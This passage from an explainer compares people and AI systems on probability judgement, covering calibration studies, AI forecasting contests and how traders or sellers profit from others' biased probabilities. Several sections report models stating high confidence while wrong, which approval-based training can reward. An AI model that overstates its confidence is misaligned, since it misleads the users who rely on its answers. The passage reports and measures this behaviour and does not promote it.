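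Other models contradicted themselves more when they answered questions separately. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether a student will pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama scored the answers by a quantity they call skew:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

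Skew should be zero, but no model averaged zero. Fourteen models had positive averages, from 4 to 17 points, including 10 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −8. When a question stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive skew as optimism and negative skew as pessimism. But skew equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so overestimating failure raises it as much as overestimating success. A model that gives each a 60% chance has a skew of 20, even though it rates them equally likely. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models are optimistic, though they are good evidence that the models are incoherent.

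Incoherence can also grow with the number of outcomes. Li and colleagues ran their coherence test on Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 cases with three possible labels each, for example that one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. When they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. When they asked about each of the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. Someone who bet on all three labels, using these probabilities as prices, would pay £1.14 on average to receive £1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

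The extra 14 points come mostly from one small bias. Exactly one of three labels applies in each case, so the average probability for a label should be 33.3%. Jev's average was 38.0%, which is 4.7 points too high, and across three labels that adds up to about 14 points. People's estimates for drizzle, showers and storms would add up to too much for a similar reason. The excess is easy to remove for Jev, whose probabilities always summed to 1 when Li and colleagues put all three labels in one multiple-choice question.

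Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had a different bias, which depended on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. Li and colleagues first used the model's internal probabilities for the words "yes" and "no". Measured this way, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. A coherence score therefore depends on the method of questioning as well as the model.

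### Everyday inferences without a right answer

Many of the probabilities that people need can't be calculated from a formula or base rate. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements on 210 inferences of this kind, including how likely it is that a region's crops perished after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rated each one 30 times.

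Models' ratings mostly matched people's for inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely. For the inferences in between, people gave many intermediate ratings and models rarely did. In 90 of 100 samples of written reasoning, the models considered alternatives, but their final ratings still tended towards the ends of the scale. Kamath and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on 30 inferences, and the typical rating did not change significantly for any of them.

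Nobody knows the true probabilities, so people's ratings can't be treated as the correct answers. Their average ratings are stable, though, since a new group of people gave almost the same ones. The models' repeated answers also varied less than the answers of different people. This comparison is a little unfair, since one person asked 30 times would probably vary less than 30 people do. But the models still didn't vary as much as people when told to answer as different people. A user who gets the same number each time they ask a model a question may take this as a sign of certainty, even though a group of people would have disagreed.

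### LifeEval and the life tables

Researchers usually need many answers to check a model's confidence. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states its confidence that the guess is within a given margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Nobody has to wait for a death, because US Social Security life tables give the chance qⱼ that someone aged j dies before the next birthday. For a person who has reached age a, the chance of dying within r years of a guess k is

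p = Σ qᵢ × (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

where i runs over the ages from k − r to k + r that the person can still reach. The product is the chance of surviving to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age.

Suppose a man has reached 80, and the chance of dying within a year is 6% at 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. If the model guesses that he will die at 81, give or take a year, its chance of being right is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, or about 20%. A stated confidence of 50% would be about 30 points too high.

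Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models:

| Models | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and both groups came close to that. They differed mainly in how well they judged their guesses. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Some of this difference may be because the reasoning models are newer or larger, not because they reason. But DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 on the same base model, and R1 had an expected calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3, which suggests that the later training matters.

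The models also showed a hard-easy effect, as people do. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34% and the true chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. In studies of people, luck in the scores can create part of this effect, but it can't in LifeEval, where the scores are exact probabilities. The models didn't adjust their confidence enough as the difficulty changed. The same tendency appeared in the other question sets, where the models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia.

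LifeEval doesn't show that reasoning models are better calibrated than people, because no people took it. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and may have seen the life tables in training.

### Looking back on a finished task

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested people and chatbots on the same tasks. In one, they had 15 seconds to recognise each of 20 quick sketches. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions with "more" or "fewer", such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Before each task they estimated how many answers they would get right, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

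| Task | Who | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

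People judged their own performance on the sketch task better than the chatbots did. People's estimates of their scores improved after the task, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated its score at 14 out of 20. Cash and colleagues suggest that people, unlike chatbots, can draw on their experience of doing the task, such as how hard it was to name a drawing.

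The trivia results don't support treating this as a general difference between people and chatbots, although the university's press release, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, presents it as one. After the trivia, people thought they had got fewer than 11 answers right, the average score from tossing a coin. The two Claude models both became more accurate about their own scores and judged them better than people judged theirs. In another trivia task, about life at an unnamed university, people's overestimate of their score fell from 2.5 to 1.3 questions out of 30, while ChatGPT-4o's stayed above 6.

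Cash and colleagues also measured resolution, which is how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, meaning that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first set of trivia questions, people scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet scored 0.65. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT scored 0.76. The study also included predictions of football games and Oscar winners, with mixed results. Forecasting tournaments provide far larger samples of predictions.

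All these chatbots were free versions from 2023 to early 2025, so Gemini's failure with the sketches is weak evidence about what current models can recognise. But it shows that a model can stay highly confident even when it does a task very badly.

### How training for approval affects confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human feedback. People compare its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Unlike the Brier score, human approval is not a proper scoring rule, because a confident wrong answer is not penalized if the rater doesn't notice the mistake.

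The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that the model's internal probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before this later training (ECE 0.007) and less so afterwards (ECE 0.074). That model is now several generations old, and the result is for internal probabilities rather than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than internal probabilities in the three later models for which they could compare them.

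Later training reduces skew in some models and increases it in others. Cho and Koshiyama compared chat models with the base models they were built from. Skew was 6 to 16 points lower in the chat model in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 15 to 41 points higher in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. The Llama figures are less certain because two of the base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Jev's developer says it trained the model specifically to give calibrated probabilities, so the same general method can reward calibration instead of approval.

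### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge on more than 40 topics and lets models decline to answer. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

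In autumn 2026, some leading models nearly always declined to answer when they didn't know a fact, while others guessed at least half the time. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

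This rate does not measure calibration, because it ignores how confident the model was and how many questions it got right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 60%, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined. Another model declines 90 questions, answers the other ten with complete certainty, and gets five of them wrong. Its rate is 5 in 95, or about 5%, although it is overconfident by 50 percentage points on the questions it answered.

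A model can lower its hallucination rate by often declining to answer, even if it knows little and is a poor judge of what it knows. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% of answers correct. The firm's main index partly addresses this problem by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving nothing for declining. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A well-calibrated model that guessed only in those cases would still be wrong sometimes, so its hallucination rate would not be zero.

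### Where the advantage lies

Models have the clearest advantage over people when a question supplies all the relevant numbers. A patient who knows a test's error rates and the base rate of the disease would usually do better to give them to a current model than to guess the chance of having the disease. Models also have an advantage on related probabilities when they answer them together, so it helps to list all the outcomes in one question. When the questions are asked separately, a model's answers may contradict one another, and it's less clear how models compare with people, because few studies have given both the same separate questions.

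For confidence in factual answers, the choice of model matters more than whether the judge is a person or a machine. On the same trivia questions, Claude Sonnet estimated its own score more accurately than people estimated theirs, while Gemini was less accurate than people. People did better when looking back on the sketches, but that advantage may no longer hold against the models of late 2026. For everyday inferences with no known probability, the evidence favours neither people nor models.

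Someone who chooses the questions can exploit a model's overconfidence on hard ones, just as they can a person's. For example, a salesperson could steer a customer towards obscure questions that the customer's chatbot answers confidently but often wrongly.

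## Can AI systems forecast events better than people?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were clearly more accurate than ordinary members of the public and about as accurate as the best human forecasters, at least on short-term questions with clear answers. Their accuracy on other kinds of question is less certain. Forecasting questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until spring, differ from trivia questions and medical-test problems because nobody knows the answers yet. A model therefore can't have memorised them in training.

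### How a forecasting system works

The strongest systems use software to make an ordinary language model search, forecast several times, and combine and correct the results. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater.

Suppose the concert organiser wants to know whether a rail strike will go ahead on the day of her concert. The system has several copies of a model, called agents, research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found. One agent might search for news of the pay talks, read that they have resumed, and then search for how often this union has called off strikes after talks resumed. The agents then give their probabilities that the strike will go ahead, say 55%, 60% and 85%.

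The agents disagree because one has missed an important article or relied on the wrong base rate, or because a model's output varies at random. A plain average removes much of this noise and is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it was used only to identify what the agents disagreed about and run more searches to settle it. In this example, it might find that the agent that forecast 85% had used only articles from before the talks resumed.

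The last step corrects a bias. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, for example by saying 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which turns the combined forecast p into a final forecast q:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

The developers choose a and b to fit past forecasts and outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%. These forecasts were too cautious, although models are often overconfident about hard factual questions. Khaw and colleagues used the same kind of formula to describe the biases of individual people.

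On one set of questions, search improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114 (lower is better), but it can also expose a system to planted news. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. It also estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself.

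### Parity on past events

Alur and colleagues tested their system on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had asked members of the public and superforecasters the same questions in 2024. Some questions came from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The researchers also collected a harder set of questions from busy markets on politics, economics and technology.

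| Brier score (lower is better) | All 498 ForecastBench questions | The 76 from markets | 1,610 harder market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, median forecast | 0.145 | 0.104 | – |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.111 | 0.074 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 model by itself | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market price | – | 0.097 | 0.111 |

The system did about as well as the superforecasters and much better than the public. On the harder questions it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

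The system was tested on events that had already happened, so its searches could turn up the answer. For example, a search for analysis of Google's share price as of July 2024 may return an article that was later updated with the December price. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information in this way. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes their study as the most careful of its kind but still doesn't treat such tests as proof of parity. More convincing evidence comes from contests in which nobody knows the outcomes yet.

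### ForecastBench

ForecastBench now releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than the average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. An example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or wound at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date.

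The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different ones, so their plain Brier scores aren't comparable. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the squared error of the market price m on the day that forecasts were due:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

If the market says 80%, a forecaster says 90% and the event happens, the forecaster gets 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster gets 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. It then adds back the average difficulty so the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

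Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast beat every language model in 2024 but had fallen to 22nd place by October 2025. The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

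In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out luck, so the institute describes the systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median. The institute said that the results fitted parity better than a win for AI.

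### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a separate contest called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site compete against bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions and pooled each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. On a yes/no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

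100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which is roughly the score a bot would get for giving a 49% chance to something that happened, if the professionals had given it 60%. By spring 2026, the bots had improved to −1.25.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is like the professionals saying 60% where the bots say 59.8%. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large in either direction would be almost certain even if the teams were equally good. This doesn't prove that they are, because the gap and p-value together imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The bots' true level could be anywhere from about 56%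 to 64% where the professionals say 60%.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, even though one of the 274 bots might have been expected to reach the top by luck. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Pooling seems to help the bots more than it helps the professionals, but only when the bots are good. A team of all 274 scored −12.

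### Is the comparison with superforecasters fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals.

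The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The old snapshot was still a demanding benchmark, because it combined the forecasts of about eight superforecasters per question. FutureEval avoids both problems, since its professionals make new forecasts every season and can confer. In July, Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus' contests as more recent evidence, saying the professionals had always won them "by a large margin". In the two seasons published since then, the professionals won by margins too small to distinguish from luck.

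Another objection is that the top entry probably owes its rank partly to luck, because ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 of them, including the superforecasters, with the market price on market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 were clearly worse than the price and none was clearly better.

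Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them was really better, luck would make about two look significantly better. Dominus replies that other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so it is fair to test them on their own. This defends the superforecasters' result well but Cassi's less well, because the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on much the same questions. FutureEval handles the problem better by choosing its bots on one set of questions and comparing them with people on another.

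### Copying the market price

Many ForecastBench entrants receive a recent market price with each market question, so they can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and typically differed from them by half a percentage point.

Dominus calculated how far copying alone would get a forecaster, using ForecastBench's newer 0-to-100 scale, on which always saying 50% earns 50 and higher is better:

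| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The tested models forecast much more accurately when they were given the market price, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than a system that only copied the price would. A high rank among AI systems is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

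Copying market prices doesn't explain the top scores, however. The prices shown were ten days old, and even copying the newer prices on the day forecasts were due would score only 72.3. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Alur and colleagues also tested their system without market prices and blocked it from the largest prediction markets. It scored 0.085 on the 76 market questions, better than the market price's 0.097, though this was again a test on past events.

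An AI system that relies on market prices may still be poor at noticing when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the AI system's forecast dropped below 90% for a time. The central bank cut rates, but it holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so this is a small test. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters had a better Brier score than Polymarket in 16 races (0.086 against 0.101), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. That comparison included no AI system, and a national swing can decide many races at once, so 16 races provide less evidence than 16 unrelated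 events.

### Conditional and causal questions

People who make decisions often want to know what would happen if they did something. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event given another, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with the average smart person.

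Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Imagine that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and that it stays that way whoever wins. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. The chance of a weak economy after the election is then 80% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. A voter who took this difference as an effect of the election result would wrongly conclude that electing the opposition makes a weak economy more likely.

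One remedy is to hold fixed the state of the economy before the election and anything else that might affect both the vote and the economy afterwards. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast, though an AI system could. Nobody knows how well this works, because history can't be rerun with a different winner. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

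### Forecasts of AI progress

Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Alexander's example is from summer 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one that autumn. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little, but Alexander describes errors in the same direction every year. Some experts still doubt that forecasters have a particular problem predicting AI.

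AI forecasting has surprised people in the same way. Bastani and colleagues recall a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected machines to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute announced likely parity nine months after Bastani and colleagues wrote this. An AI system's record on elections and interest rates may therefore not carry over to questions about how capable AI will be next year.

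### How large is the difference?

A calibrated forecaster who has the same confidence c in every answer gets a Brier score of c(1 − c). The public's median forecast scored 0.145 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, which is equivalent to being 82% sure of every answer and right 82% of the time. A typical member of the public would do worse, because taking the median cancels some individual errors. The AIA Forecaster's score is equivalent to 88%, the superforecasters' to 87%, and that of o3 by itself, a model from 2025, to 86%.

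The gap between people and AI systems is smaller for people who forecast regularly. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked 33rd among all 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Specialised systems do better. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that they held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer tournament. De Neufville, a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes their advantage mainly to speed, since a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

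An ordinary person is therefore likely to forecast the next few months less accurately than a current AI system. The gap becomes clear over many questions but may not show in any single one. Any average difference between the best systems and the best people is too small for existing contests to measure. An ordinary person can close much of their gap with AI systems by looking up the price on a busy prediction market. On the 1,610 harder questions, market prices were more accurate than the AIA Forecaster.

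## How can someone profit from another person's wrong probabilities?

To profit from another person's wrong probabilities, someone has to make a deal with them, such as a bet or an insurance policy. How much the other side needs to know depends on the kind of mistake. If a person's probabilities contradict one another, a trader can make a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event. If the probabilities are consistent but wrong, the trader needs more accurate ones and will profit only on average. If the person knows the odds but gives small chances too much weight, a seller can design a gamble that exploits this.

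### A certain profit from incoherent probabilities

Suppose someone makes the usual error in the Linda problem, giving a 10% chance to "bank teller" and 20% to "feminist bank teller". Suppose also that they will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 at a price equal to their probability. A trader sells them a ticket on "feminist bank teller" for 20 cents and buys a ticket on "bank teller" from them for 10 cents. The trader is now 10 cents ahead, and nothing about Linda can reverse that:

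| Linda is | Ticket they bought | Ticket they sold | Their total, including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | −$1 | −$1.10 |
| A feminist bank teller | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |

This is a Dutch book, like the bets on a claim and its negation described earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that philosophers use such bets to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

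A Dutch book is an unreliable way to make money. The person must take both bets at prices that match their stated probabilities, but most people want a margin. If they would pay no more than 14 cents for the first ticket and sell the second for no less than 16, the trader would start 2 cents behind and would no longer be sure of a profit. The person can also stop betting as soon as they notice the pattern.

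Prediction markets offer the same opportunity on a larger scale. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, a set of "yes" tickets on all three pays $1, so anyone who can buy the set for 97 cents makes 3 cents whoever wins. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders on the prediction market Polymarket made about $40 million from inconsistent prices between April 2024 and April 2025. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $1.12 million, from 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Gebele and colleagues looked only at events with several competing outcomes and counted a profit only if they could match a trader's purchases to a specific strategy.

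Market prices can be inconsistent even when each trader's beliefs are coherent. For example, one trader may pay 60 cents for a ticket on the first candidate while another pays 50 cents for a ticket on the second.

Some inconsistencies survive in public because the profit takes too long to collect. Someone who buys the set for 97 cents must wait for the election to get the dollar. Polymarket offers a shortcut, but only in one direction. It will immediately exchange a "no" ticket on candidate A and another on candidate B for $1 plus a "yes" ticket on C. The exchange is even because both sides pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. If the two "no" tickets cost $1.15 together and the "yes" ticket sells for 20 cents, the trader makes 5 cents within seconds. Gebele and colleagues found that price gaps of this kind were much rarer than those without a shortcut, and the limited evidence on duration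 suggests that they also closed faster. All but $32,000 of the $1.12 million came from trades that used the shortcut.

### An average profit from consistent but wrong ones

Suppose the concert organiser gives rain a 50% chance and dry weather 50%, when the true chance of rain is 70%. Her probabilities are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But she will sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for 50p, and a buyer who knows the true chance gains 20p per ticket on average.

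The buyer still loses the whole 50p on three days out of ten, so it matters how much they stake. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 how to choose the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their money at even odds, the average growth in the logarithm of their wealth is

g(f) = 0.7 ln(1 + f) + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when 0.7/(1 + f) = 0.3/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.4. It is then 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.082 per bet, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 8.6% per bet.

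A Kelly bettor ends up with 1.4 times their money (0.7/0.5) if it rains and 0.6 times (0.3/0.5) if it doesn't. The multiplier is the bettor's probability for what happened divided by the probability the odds implied. The Metaculus contest between bots and professional forecasters uses 100 times the logarithm of such a ratio, so a growth rate of 0.082 corresponds to a lead of 8.2 points. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points. Even if that lead wasn't luck, a bettor with the same advantage would gain only about a quarter of one per cent per bet, before fees.

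Better probabilities also take time to produce a profit. The Kelly bettor has about a 35% chance of having less money than at the start after ten bets, and about a 2% chance after 100 bets. Staking too much can remove the advantage altogether. A bettor who knows the true chance of rain but stakes 80% of their money each time has a growth rate of −0.071.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the bettor thinks the chance of rain is 70% but it is really 60%, staking 40% of their money each time is too much, and their money slowly shrinks even though they are right to bet on rain. An AI system that usually picks the right side of a bet could still lose money if its probabilities are too extreme.

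### Selling to people who overweight small chances

Someone can profit from probability weighting even when both sides know the odds. In the weighting formula described earlier, a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.055. In the same study, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x dollars feels worth x to the power of 0.88. A 1% chance of $100 then feels worth 0.055 × 100^0.88, or about 3.2. A certain gain of about $3.70 feels worth the same, but the 1% chance pays only $1 on average.

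That doesn't mean that the person would pay $3.70 for it. By the same estimates, a loss hurts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. If paying feels like a loss, the most they would pay is about $1.50. A seller can do better by offering larger and rarer prizes. Each ticket in this table, which uses the same estimates, is worth $1 on average:

| Prize | Chance of winning | Equally attractive certain gain | Highest price, if paying feels like a loss |
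|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | $3.70 | $1.50 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $17 | $6.70 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $69 | $28 |

If the prize becomes 100 times larger and 100 times rarer, the ticket's average payout stays at $1. But the prize feels about 58 times as good, while its weight falls by a factor of only about 17, so the ticket becomes about three and a half times as attractive. The formulas set no limit on how many times this can be repeated.

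*Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) proved a general version of this result. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, which includes probability weighting and a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. Under conditions that almost every published version of the theory meets, a firm that cares only about its average profit can expect to take any amount from a customer who chooses this way. Whatever gamble the firm offers, there is another that both it and the customer would prefer, so standard market models have no stable outcome.

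In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas give a simpler example in which the chance of winning stays fixed and the stakes grow. They assume that $1,000 feels exactly 1,000 times as good as $1 and that losses don't hurt more than equal gains please. A buyer who gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 will then be barely willing to accept a bet with a 1% chance of winning $100 and a 99% chance of losing $5.85. The seller makes $4.79 on average. If the seller multiplies both amounts by 1,000, the buyer will still accept, and the seller's average profit will rise to $4,790.

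In practice, budgets limit these profits. A customer with $50 can't lose more than $50, so the seller in this example could expect to make at most about $41 from one bet. The seller must also be able to pay the prize, and the customer must believe it can. The theorem also assumes that larger prizes keep feeling better. If nothing felt better than winning $1 million, rarer prizes would eventually become less attractive, because their weight would keep falling while their value stayed the same.

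Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, points out that a limit on how bad losses can feel has the opposite effect. A person who can declare bankruptcy may hardly care whether they owe £1 million or £2 million. A seller can therefore offer them an item that will probably be free but has a small chance of bringing an enormous bill, and can double that bill without putting them off much. Hinnosaar designs an auction that works this way. The highest bidder gets the item and pays either nothing or a very large sum, depending on the second-highest bid. The other bidders pay nothing. The auction has no lottery, so a ban on gambling might not cover it, and the seller's profit depends mainly on how much money the bidders have. Hinnosaar knows of no seller who uses such an auction.

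Hinnosaar argues that buyers who behave as nearly all published versions of prospect theory predict would be vulnerable to this auction. However, Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates for losses don't meet the condition. By those estimates, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million feels as bad as losing about $20 for certain. The expected loss is only $1, so an insurer could profit from such a person more easily than the auction's seller could.

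### Loot boxes

Video game companies sell similar gambles. A loot box is a purchase that gives the player a small chance of getting the item they want. In *Genshin Impact*, a box costs about $2 and has a 0.6% chance of containing a particular prize. A player who buys 90 boxes without finding the prize is given it anyway, which will happen to about 58% of players who keep buying. The game took in $3 billion in its first year.

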